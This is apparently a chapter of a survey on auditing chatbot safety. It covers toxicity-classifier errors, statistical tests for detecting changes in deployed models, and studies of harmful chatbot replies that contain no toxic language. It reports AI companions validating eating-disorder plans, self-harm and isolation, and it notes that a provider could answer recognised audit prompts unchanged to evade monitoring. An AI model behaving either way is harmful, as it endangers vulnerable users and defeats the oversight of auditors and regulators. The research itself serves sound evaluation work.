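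Auditors can rely too much on the scores when choosing which replies to review. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting selection by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. Low-scoring items then had almost no chance of selection, so the few that were selected and turned out to be violations each stood for a huge number of others. Toxicity audits face this problem because coded hate, such as Grok's remark about Hitler, can get a low score. Giving every reply a minimum chance of selection reduces the problem.

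When the team made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the relative error of the estimates stayed within 0.3 percent, but the intervals widened by up to 63 percent. A bad risk score therefore doesn't bias the result, but it does mean that more labels are needed for the same precision. A language model does the labelling at Pinterest, so its mistakes still have to be corrected. The team has people check a subsample drawn with the same probabilities, because error rates measured on a convenient set of examples may not match those on the content that users see.

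An auditor with access to the model's weights can apply a similar idea before any replies exist. *Estimating Tail Risks* altered a model to make it unsafe and used the altered version to estimate how likely the original was to produce harmful outputs.

### When the error rates are not constant

The Rogan-Gladen formula applies the same sensitivity and specificity to every reply, although the classifier makes more mistakes on some replies than on others. This does little harm to an estimate of the overall rate if the labelled replies are a random sample, because the differences average out. They do not average out when the auditor compares groups of replies.

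Suppose half of the writing chatbot's users write in African-American English and half in standard English, and the chatbot adapts its style to each. For both groups, 1 percent of its replies are toxic. The classifier wrongly flags 1.5 percent of harmless replies in African-American English and 0.5 percent of harmless replies in standard English, so its overall specificity is 99 percent. The flag rates are 2.29 and 1.30 percent. If the auditor corrects both with the overall specificity, the estimates are 1.63 and 0.37 percent. These average to the true 1 percent, but the chatbot now appears more than four times as toxic to one group as to the other, and the gap is wider than before the correction.

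The formula subtracts the same amount from both flag rates, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. It then divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is less than 1, so the gap grows. This restores a real difference to its proper size, but it also enlarges a difference that comes from the classifier's mistakes.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, show this happening with real data. They had Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, label 1.25 million news-site comments that crowd workers had already judged. The model tended to misclassify direct address as an attack. It labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" or similar word and 51 percent of those with four or more. For a single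 human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 percent.

People say "you" more often when they are replying to each other, so the mistake created a false trend. With each further level of replies in a discussion, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's labels. The standard correction more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points. Yet the same correction works well for the overall rate. In a sample of about 60,000 comments, Haiku flagged 22.3 percent, including about 65 percent of the toxic comments and 19 percent of the others. The correction reduces the 22.3 percent to roughly 7.6 percent, close to the crowd's 7.5 percent.

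To check that the word "you" was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" throughout that sample and had Haiku label the sample again. This removed two thirds of the distortion. Telling the model that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself increased the distortion, as did showing it the comment each reply answered. All seven language models they tested flagged non-toxic comments too often when they contained "you", although the effect on the trend varied and was close to zero for one model.

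A classifier can have this problem even when it agrees well with human labels overall. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. Yue and Vance prove that a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 on these comments, far higher than that of any language model they tested, could still produce estimates anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which few comments it mislabeled.

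Yue and Vance got a different result for chatbots when they tested Haiku on 78,874 messages from dialogues in which people had tried to provoke the chatbots. Harmless messages containing "you" were no more likely to be flagged than those without it (a difference of −0.2 points), although messages with three or more such words were still flagged more often than messages with none. Most safe messages addressed the other party both early and late in these dialogues, so the word could not create a false trend over the conversation.

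Haiku had the opposite problem in these dialogues. According to the human labels, the share of unsafe messages rose by 1.02 points with each turn. When Yue and Vance asked Haiku specifically about unsafe messages and showed it the previous turn, its answers showed a rise of only 0.52 points, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed about half of the increase. These results concern one model and one set of deliberately hostile dialogues, so they don't show that a judge will score the word "you" fairly in ordinary chatbot replies.

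An auditor who wants to compare products, languages or months should therefore have people label replies from each one and estimate the error rates separately. This multiplies the cost, because each group needs enough harmless replies to measure its specificity. Yue and Vance propose a cheaper method, Threadsafe, which sends people the comments that most affect the comparison and whose labels are hardest to predict, then reweights them as Pinterest does. In simulated audits, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the crowd's labels from no change.

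## Detecting change in a deployed chatbot

Labelling fresh replies every month is expensive, and an auditor who has already examined a chatbot thoroughly may only need to know whether it still behaves the same way. For example, a regulator that approved the writing chatbot in March might want to check in September that the product on sale is the same. If both versions answer the same prompts and the same classifier scores their replies, many of the classifier's mistakes affect both versions equally. The auditor can then compare the versions without estimating sensitivity or specificity.

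Providers often change their models without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 access points to language models every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words, or pieces of words, of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities means something has changed. They found 37 suspected changes, at 7 of the 10 providers. Of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23 percent of the access points they tried on one large marketplace revealed the probabilities.

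Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that requirement by finding prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, so that even a tiny change to the model can alter which one is more likely. They also point out that some changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's replies worse and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

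Neither method can show whether a chatbot has become ruder, because new computer chips could trigger the same alert as a new system prompt. These checks take few resources and are most useful for deciding when to test for toxicity directly.

### Betting on a difference

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test designed for companies that keep training their models and want to know about side effects, and for regulators that can only send prompts and read the replies.

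The test works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two versions get different toxicity scores. For each prompt, both versions reply, the classifier scores both replies, and a small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The betting score for that prompt is

*S* = (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε),

where *b* is the toxicity score of the old version's reply and *b*′ that of the new version's reply. The tolerance, ε, is zero if the auditor wants to detect any change at all. Each betting score multiplies the bettor's wealth, and the auditor rejects "no change" as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the risk of a false alarm that the auditor accepts. If α is 0.05, the target is 20.

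Suppose the new version produced high toxicity scores more often than the old version on earlier prompts. The network might then turn a toxicity score of 0.10 into 0.05 and one of 0.84 into −0.05. If the old version's next reply scores 0.10 and the new version's scores 0.84, the betting score with no tolerance is 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.1, and wealth grows by 10 percent. If the toxicity scores are swapped, the betting score is 0.9 and wealth shrinks. After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far to make wealth grow as fast as possible, but the bettor can use the retrained network only on later prompts. Otherwise the bettor could win by fitting chance differences in replies already scored.

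If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the average betting score is 1. Wealth can still rise by luck, but the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped at 20 would end up with more than 1 on average, since 0.05 × 20 = 1, and no strategy can make an average profit from fair bets. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole series of bets, so the auditor can check wealth after every batch, stop as soon as it reaches 20, or collect more replies if the result is unclear.

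An ordinary significance test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and runs the test once. Repeating it after each batch raises that rate. Richter and colleagues repeated a standard test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, in this way on pairs of identical models. It produced 4 false alarms in 72 runs, compared with 1 for the betting test. These counts are too small to establish a difference, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it.

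A tolerance ε above zero lets the chatbot change a little without setting off the test. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average value of φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator of the betting score averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than exp(ε), the average betting score is still at most 1 and the limit on false alarms still holds.

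The tolerance also slows the test. In a simplified case where every prompt multiplies wealth by 1.1, the test stops after 32 prompts, because 1.1³¹ is about 19.2 and 1.1³² is about 21.1. With ε = 0.05, each prompt multiplies wealth by only 1.1/exp(0.05), or about 1.046, and the test needs 67 prompts. With ε = 0.1, wealth would shrink at every prompt and the test would never stop.

Choosing a tolerance is difficult because the distance isn't measured in percentage points of toxicity. If the classifier returned only flags, the distance would be slightly smaller than the difference between the two flag rates. A tolerance of 0.05 would then let the writing chatbot's flag rate rise from 1.79 to 6.79 percent, far too much for a company that has promised to stay below 1.5 percent.

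### Results on altered models

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three fairly small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They trained each one further on unsafe answers to undo its safety training, and saved ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training. The original models and the altered copies then continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored the continuations.

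With no tolerance and α at 0.05, the team ran the test 48 times on each checkpoint, using up to 2,000 prompts per run. The test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for the more heavily altered ones. To measure false alarms, the team compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds so that the replies varied. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent for all three models, although with 24 runs per model that means at most one false alarm each.

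The team concludes that hundreds of prompts can be enough to detect a change, but detecting one in ordinary conversations might take many more. Suppose the writing chatbot's true toxicity rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, which raises its flag rate from 1.79 to 2.58 percent. A betting test that used only flags would typically need about 4,000 prompts to detect this, even if it made the best possible bets from the start. Using the full scores could reduce that number, because they carry more information than flags.

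The experiments with a tolerance tested whether training a model on unrelated tasks makes it more toxic, a side effect that earlier researchers had noticed. Richter and colleagues trained five copies of Llama 3 on different groups of tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and average toxicity rose. The most toxic copy had been trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was even more toxic than a copy trained to refuse fewer requests.

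The lowest tolerance the team tried, 0.0038, was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings, which control how random the replies are. At that tolerance, the test detected all five copies every time. It detected a copy less often as the tolerance approached that copy's distance from the original, as it should. For one copy, however, the test raised false alarms in 3 of 24 runs at two of the tolerances. That could be chance, but the distances are also hard to estimate. For two of the deliberately corrupted checkpoints, the estimated distance kept growing until the team had used all of RealToxicityPrompts.

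An auditor can sensibly base the tolerance on a change they already accept, such as different sampling settings, but the result depends heavily on which change they pick. In a separate experiment on translation, the team set the tolerance to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. For small models, the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test nearly always detected a switch to a better translator within 100 prompts. For larger models, the tolerance was more than eight times as high, and the test found no significant difference between the two models in 600 prompts.

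### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means only that the toxicity scores have changed. The test detects changes in either direction, so the chatbot may have become more polite. The auditor still has to compare the scores and read some of the replies.

The change may also be something the classifier mistakes for toxicity, such as quoting users' insults more often. Richter and colleagues found that adding random noise to the scores made the test slower but didn't reduce the share of altered models it eventually caught. A classifier that scored every reply somewhat too high would do no harm. Mistakes that affect one version more than the other are a bigger problem because they don't cancel out, as Yue and Vance found when they compared comments with and without the word "you".

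The chatbot may have changed even if there is no alarm, because wealth may not have reached 20 yet. The result also applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor used. For example, an auditor who uses half-sentences from web pages might not discover that a new system prompt makes the chatbot copy the tone of angry users. The researchers warn that their test isn't designed to find very isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. A provider that recognised the auditor's prompts could also keep answering them as before while changing everything else, a risk that Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge for their hourly checks.

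Even a perfect test for change couldn't show that the old version was acceptable. For example, a chatbot that insulted a third of its users in both March and September would pass.

Newer methods can provide positive evidence that an update did no serious harm. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) has people label only the inputs on which the old and new models disagree, since neither model can be worse where both give the same answer. In trials on updates that needed human labels, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random. The method suits models that sort inputs into categories much better than chatbots, which rarely write the same reply twice, and its guarantee does not cover open-ended text scored by a judge.

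*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses bets to decide whether an update made a model better, worse or no different, within a tolerance. An LLM judge predicts which version answered each prompt correctly, and human labels correct its predictions. The paper tests the method on questions with right answers, but an auditor could adapt it by having people label whether the old reply, the new reply, both or neither were toxic.

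People still need to check some prompts for which the judge's confidence is 99 percent. If such prompts are rarely selected, one surprising label will count very heavily, and the bettor has to keep every bet small to avoid being wiped out by it. Zhou and colleagues found that a common rule, which concentrates labels on uncertain prompts, needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent. Their method sets a minimum chance of selection for each prompt, based on how badly wrong the judge could be.

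Frequent updates also make a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 harmless updates has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Balachandran's method spreads a single error budget over the whole series. An auditor could do the same with Richter's test by setting α to 0.025 for the first update and halving it for each update after that, which raises the wealth targets to 40, 80 and so on.

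Small changes can also add up. Suppose an auditor compares each update with the previous version and tolerates an increase of 0.5 percentage points in the toxicity rate. Ten updates that each raised the rate by 0.3 points would all pass, but the total increase would be 3 points. *TAME* (2026), a study of AI systems that repeatedly revise themselves, found in simulations that comparing each version only with the last accepted one did not prevent gradual losses unless the tolerance was zero. The auditor should therefore also compare each new version with the one that passed the original audit.

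### When the classifier changes

A comparison over time also requires a classifier that stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without announcing every update, and users could not go back to an earlier version.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts that Perspective scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 in the version published in 2020 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 percent drop, although its two counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

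Many of the new scores were clearly better. The older version had given "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" a score of 0.84, and the newer one gave it 0.11. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The newer version also caught some inventive compound swearwords that the older one had missed. But even an improvement to the classifier can invalidate a comparison over time. An auditor who compared a chatbot's scores from 2020 with its scores from 2023 could have reported a large fall in toxicity even if the chatbot's replies had not changed.

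Rankings of models changed too. HELM, a Stanford University benchmark, adds models over time, and its published results came from whichever version of Perspective was running when each model joined. In April 2023, about six months after HELM launched, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models. The share flagged as toxic changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent.

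Some of these changes in rank reflect how close together the models were. One Microsoft model lost two places even though its share stayed at 9.6 percent. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a reader looking only for the best models would have reached much the same conclusion.

Mixing old and new scores can also make a new technique look better than it is, because researchers often copy the scores of competing methods from earlier papers rather than rescore the text. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had been published only a few months before Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its output with the newer version of Perspective. The highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 0.332 to 0.236. When they rescored the competing methods too, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had in the original comparison.

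After 31 December 2026, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to rescore anything with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a separate tool has fallen, and the company won't directly help users move to another one. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and higher usage limits only until February 2026. Auditors who already have access can still score their saved replies before the service closes.

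Hartmann and colleagues published an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run another classifier on the same texts and see how its scores relate to Perspective's. The archive contains identifiers rather than the texts, so researchers first have to find the texts in the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. The two classifiers' scores may also relate differently for a particular chatbot's replies. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for comparisons with past results.

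### Keeping results comparable

The most useful precaution is to save the replies, along with their prompts and dates, so that an auditor can rescore them if the classifier changes. Suppose a classifier flagged 1.79 percent of the writing chatbot's replies in March and 1.20 percent in September, but its maker updated it in between. If the updated classifier flags only 1.10 percent of the saved March replies, the whole drop came from the update, and the chatbot may even have become slightly more toxic.

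Richter's test avoids this problem if the auditor scores both versions' replies at the same time with the same classifier. The auditor can also run the test after the provider has withdrawn the old version, if they saved enough of its replies and can send the same prompts to the new one.

An auditor can check whether a classifier has changed by rescoring a small control set of texts at every audit. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks such as HELM, and recommend fully rescoring every model if the control results change. They also ask researchers to publish their models' replies and the date they scored them.

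Auditors can prevent unannounced changes to the classifier by pinning it, which means keeping and using one exact version. For a guard model or an LLM judge, this includes the prompt and settings. Auditors have less control over online services. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can change the model behind "omni-moderation-latest" without changing the name.

A pinned classifier gradually goes out of date as people invent new slurs and coded phrases. If a chatbot starts using these, the classifier may miss them, and the auditor will see no change. The auditor eventually has to replace the classifier, preferably after running the old and new ones on the same replies.

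The best way to connect the two sets of results is to have people label some of those replies. A control set can show that the scores have changed, but the auditor needs human labels to tell whether they have moved closer to people's judgements. The labels also provide the error rates required to estimate an absolute toxicity rate with each classifier. The auditor should add newly labelled replies from time to time, because a classifier that does well on a chatbot's replies from 2026 may do worse on its replies from 2028.

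## Harmful replies that contain no toxic language

A toxicity classifier would miss some harmful replies even if it never went out of date and always agreed with careful readers about which replies were rude, disrespectful, hateful or threatening. For example, a user might tell a writing chatbot, "I'm going to stop taking my heart medicine because it makes me too tired to write," and get the answer, "That's a brave decision, and your novel deserves it." The classifier would be right not to flag that reply, because it isn't toxic, but the reply could contribute to the user's death.

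### Kinds of harm that need no rude words

Polite replies can do several kinds of harm, and an auditor needs different information to spot each one. These examples are invented.

| Kind of harm | Example | What the auditor needs besides the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a dangerous plan | Praising a user's decision to stop taking heart medicine | The user's message |
| Encouraging dependence | "You can always talk to me instead," to a user who keeps cancelling plans with friends | The user's situation, often from earlier conversations |
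| Giving harmful instructions politely | Writing a friendly email that tricks its reader into revealing a password | The purpose of the text |
| False claims | "Yes, those two medicines are safe together," when they aren't | The facts |
| Covert stereotypes | Writing references that praise men for brilliance and women for kindness | Replies to many other users |
| Harm that builds up | Agreeing every day that a user's neighbours are probably spying on them | The whole history |

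A classifier that reads only the reply lacks the information in the last column. Politeness can add to the harm, since a courteous email is more likely to trick its reader than a rude one. Covert stereotypes differ from the coded hate that classifiers often miss, because each reference may be unobjectionable by itself, and the bias appears only when someone compares many of them.

False claims may be the most common of these harms. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed publicly reported incidents involving AI applications and found that misinformation was the most frequent hazard. It also tested whether guardrails and moderation systems would have prevented the incidents, and found a significant gap in protection. However, publicly reported incidents are not a random sample of failures. A chatbot that embarrasses a company with a false promise may get more attention than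 one that encourages a lonely user to stay at home.

### Replies that look safe on their own

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes DiaSafety, an early dataset for testing this problem, with about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply, mostly from Reddit and some written by chatbots. The unsafe replies insult the user indirectly, ignore a risk to the user's health, give medical advice without any qualification, agree with a toxic message, or express a biased opinion. In one example, a user mentions flying over Cape Verde and the chatbot bets that "the people there are pretty lazy". The reply doesn't name any group, so a reader needs the user's message to know whom it insults.

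When Perspective API and Detoxify scored only the replies, they caught 6.3 and 5.3 percent of the unsafe ones, respectively. Sun and colleagues had already removed replies that Detoxify scored above 0.3 and those that human annotators considered unsafe without the context. This filtering made low detection rates almost inevitable, so the results don't show what share of all harmful replies the classifiers would miss.

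When the user's message was included with the reply, Perspective caught 62.3 percent of the unsafe replies but also flagged 45.1 percent of the safe ones. Labelling the replies at random did almost as well, flagging about half of each group. Perspective was probably scoring toxic language in the users' messages, which is a poor guide to whether the chatbot's answer was acceptable.

Sun and colleagues then trained their own classifier on pairs of messages and replies. It caught 85.8 percent of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 14.1 percent of the safe ones. Including the user's message helped much more with some kinds of harm than others. It raised the share of correct flags from 54 to 83 percent for indirect insults, but only from 90 to 97 percent for medical advice, since the reply usually contains enough medical language to identify it as medical advice.

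This was a large improvement, but it would not be enough to measure a rare harm. If 100 of 10,000 replies were unsafe, the new classifier would catch about 86 of them and wrongly flag about 1,400 others. Human labels would not easily solve this problem either, because the annotators' agreement on whether a reply ignored a risk to the user's health was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

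The team also used DiaSafety to compare chatbots. Detoxify flagged 6.7 percent of replies from the largest version of DialoGPT and 18.3 percent from the largest version of Plato-2, so an auditor who measured only toxicity would have preferred DialoGPT. But when users' messages concerned mental health, the team's classifier found that DialoGPT ignored or worsened the risk in 40.3 percent of its replies, compared with 10.9 percent for Plato-2. Both chatbots are long obsolete, and the messages were chosen to provoke unsafe replies, but the reversal shows that a low toxicity rate can be a poor guide to other harms.

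### Toxicity scores and human readings of the same replies

The most direct comparison for a deployed chatbot comes from Comment Robert, which replies to people's posts on the Chinese social network Weibo without being asked. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,946 of these exchanges from an online community that calls itself the "Robert Victims Alliance". Robert's replies had low average toxicity and insult scores on Perspective API.

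The team then read some of the exchanges, focusing on those in which the user had been upset but Perspective's score was low. They found replies that joked about or endorsed despair and self-harm. When one user complained that somebody had confiscated their blades, an early version of Robert cheerfully suggested an alternative. Other users felt mocked by exaggerated praise for ordinary posts, even though the praise contained no offensive words.

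The study confirms that real users receive such replies, but it can't show how often, because people chose which exchanges to submit and the researchers looked for harm where users had already complained. Some of the low scores may also reflect how Perspective handles Chinese, since its scores can differ greatly between languages. A classifier that was more accurate in Chinese might have caught some of the harsher jokes, though probably not the excessive praise.

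### Replika's supportive replies

Companion apps, which act as a friend or romantic partner, are a good place to look for harmful replies that aren't hostile, because their makers design them to be warm. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, one of the largest of these apps, with nine simulated users. Two had depression, two had anxiety, two had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and two had an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who blame women for their lack of romantic relationships.

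Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, wrote the simulated users' messages from descriptions that a clinical psychologist had reviewed. Each user first spent about 40 exchanges getting to know Replika, because companion apps can behave differently towards a new account. The conversations then moved through scenarios on sensitive subjects. Five scenarios, such as sharing financial details, applied to every user, and each of the five types of user had four more, for a total of 25. A second program checked that each message suited the character and the scenario before it was sent, and requested a new version if it didn't.

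This produced 1,674 exchanges. An emotion classifier found that curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8 percent of Replika's replies and caring in 20.7 percent. Anger and disgust each appeared in fewer than 1 percent. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, nevertheless labelled 15.2 percent of the replies harmful. (The paper's breakdown by type of user adds up to 237 harmful replies, or 14.2 percent.)

Nearly all the harmful replies supported the user or mirrored what the user had said. Supportive and mirroring replies made up 91 percent of Replika's replies, and by the paper's breakdown about 15 percent of them were harmful, compared with 2 of the other 152 replies. They were most often harmful when users said they intended to do something risky, where the judge found 71.8 percent of them harmful. For example, when a user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika answered,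 "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what."

The rate of harmful replies varied greatly between scenarios. It was 62.5 percent in two of the eating-disorder scenarios, 56.2 percent when users with PTSD talked about drinking or drugs, and 46.9 percent when users with depression withdrew from other people. In one reply to a user who was withdrawing, Replika said that they needed nobody else. The judge found no harmful replies when users spoke openly of suicide. Replika may handle an obvious crisis better than a less obvious one, but each of these rates appears to rest on only 32 replies to two simulated users. Even if the replies were independent, which they aren't, finding no harm in 32 would be compatible with a true rate of 9 percent.

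The overall rate also depends on the choice of conversations. The users were all vulnerable and the scenarios all risky, so 15.2 percent is not an estimate of how often Replika gives harmful replies to ordinary users. About a fifth of the exchanges were introductory small talk, which lowers the figure. The published scenario rates imply that about 18 percent of replies were harmful when the small talk is excluded.

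To check the judge, GPT-5, people labelled 250 of the exchanges, and it agreed with them 86.8 percent of the time. But if those 250 were typical, about 85 percent of them were harmless, so a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed with people almost as often. An auditor would need the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct the 15.2 percent. The replies printed in the paper are stronger evidence, because readers can see what is wrong with them.

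Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on another companion app, Character.ai, with the same users and scenarios. In 1,586 exchanges, the judge labelled 35.7 percent of the replies harmful, more than twice Replika's rate. Supportive or mirroring replies were again the main problem, and 60.3 percent of such replies to a risky intention were harmful.

The study did not run a toxicity classifier on either app. The wording of the harmful replies and the near absence of anger and disgust suggest that a classifier would have flagged few of them. That inference is reasonable for the replies about food, drinking and isolation, but less so for those about sex. The scenario on risky sexual role-play, which included violent role-play, had a harm rate of 48.6 percent and seems to account for about 70 of the harmful replies. Perspective's score for sexually explicit text, or the sexual category in OpenAI's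 moderation service, might have caught some of those. Running Detoxify on the saved exchanges would test the inference with little effort.

### Conversations about suicide

A larger study in October 2026, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), compared companion apps with general chatbots. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, simulated six people, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages of a suicidal crisis, first thinking about suicide and then planning it. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each from six products. They tested Character.ai with three characters, which made eight configurations.

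GPT-5.4 checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care, and could flag a reply for more than one. The table shows the share of conversations with five or more flags.

| Configuration | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.ai, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.ai, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.ai, best friend | 85.0% |
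| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

A toxicity classifier would probably have rated the bully the worst of the three Character.ai characters. By this measure, however, the bully's rate was less than two percentage points above the best friend's, and the therapist had the highest rate.

The companion apps' behaviour also changed as the crisis became more serious. Between the first stage and the second, replies that shamed the user, the behaviour on the list that most resembles toxicity, fell from 1.40 to 0.34 per conversation. Replies that took the place of professional care rose from 2.02 to 5.77, and the apps more often glorified suicide or helped the user towards it. An auditor who counted only insulting or shaming replies would have reported that the apps' behaviour improved.

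Recognising that a user was in danger didn't guarantee a safe answer either. Grok recognised the risk in 85 percent of its conversations, but almost the same share of its conversations had at least five harmful flags. The companion apps often listened without judging, but they referred users to crisis help far less often than the general chatbots did. An audit that measured only politeness, or even empathy, would miss the lack of referrals.

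Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but they did not check the labels that GPT-5.4 assigned to the conversations. Its error rates are therefore unknown, and it might favour GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company. Liao and colleagues caution that GPT-5.4 may detect harm more easily when the user speaks more explicitly. Such errors could change the ranking of products with similar rates. They are less likely to explain the whole gap between 92.5 and 10 percent, particularly since another company's model had the lowest rate.

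### Harm that appears over many turns

A test of single replies can miss a chatbot that gives harmful replies only after some persuasion. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models play companions in 1,300 situations, each repeated with conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Another model played the user and tried to provoke a particular kind of harm. On average, 9.8 percent of one-turn conversations contained an unsafe reply, compared with 19.7 percent at three turns, 25.1 percent at five and 28.1 percent at seven. Only 16 percent of the unsafe seven-turn conversations were already unsafe at the first reply.

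Part of this rise occurs simply because a conversation with seven replies has seven chances to include an unsafe one. If each reply had carried an independent risk of 9.8 percent, 51 percent of the seven-turn conversations would have been unsafe, far more than the team found. The results therefore don't show that each reply was more dangerous than the last. Still, an auditor who stopped after the first reply would have missed most of the failures.

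In other cases, harm builds up over many replies. One affectionate message may be harmless, but the same message every night might help cut a lonely person off from their friends. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that nobody can label a single reply as psychologically harmful, because the effect depends on the user and on what happens over time. The Microsoft researchers instead look for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. For example, a chatbot might claim to be conscious, present itself as better than human relationships, ask a user to stay because it would be lonely, or promise to agree with the user whatever the evidence.

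Their detector uses a lightweight classifier to pick out suspicious replies and sends only those to an LLM judge. Averaged over the eight behaviours, it caught 76 percent of the examples that a human annotator had identified, and 86 percent of its flags were correct. A smaller share of its flags would be correct in ordinary use, because the test replies came from prompts designed to provoke these behaviours and the team chose a sample with plenty of positive examples. The classifier makes the method affordable by reducing the number of calls to the judge, which fell by 97.1 percent on the *WildChat* logs.

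When the team applied the detector to a collection of personal conversations from research on delusions, the flags clustered in particular conversations and often appeared in neighbouring replies. A rate per reply would hide this pattern. If 1 percent of a companion app's replies included a claim to need the user, nearly every user could have received one such reply, or a few users could have received them constantly. An auditor should therefore also report how many users received such replies repeatedly. Both figures would measure only the chatbot's behaviour. Finding out whether it harmed anyone would require following the users, because chat logs don't record effects such as whether people stopped seeing their friends.

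### Judges that read the whole conversation

Toxicity classifiers were not designed to detect all these harms. Jigsaw built Perspective API for comment sections, where the problem was people being rude to one another, so missing other kinds of harm does not make it faulty. Anyone who reports a low toxicity rate as proof of safety is misinterpreting the result.

Moderation services have a similarly limited purpose. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested several on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of risk. The services separated high-risk posts from low-risk ones well, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But they scored only 0.40 at assigning the right level, because they put too many posts in the most severe one. These were people's posts, so the results don't show how well the services would judge a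 chatbot's answers. They do suggest using a moderation service to find conversations where a user may be at risk, and a more careful judge to examine the replies.

General language models can read whole conversations and look for more than toxicity. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 of them on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Each model classified each conversation as one of eight kinds of harm or as "no harm". Accuracy ranged from 26 percent for a small Llama model to about 86 percent for GPT-4o.

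The models did well on obvious subjects such as drug use, but all struggled with manipulation. Even the best model in that category was right only 75 percent of the time when it reported manipulation. Many models also flagged too many harmless conversations. Mistral Medium 3 labelled 417 of the 465 harmless conversations harmful, a false-positive rate of 90 percent. A small Qwen model had the lowest rate, 3 percent, but it classified only about half of all conversations correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false-positive rate of 9 percent and good overall accuracy.

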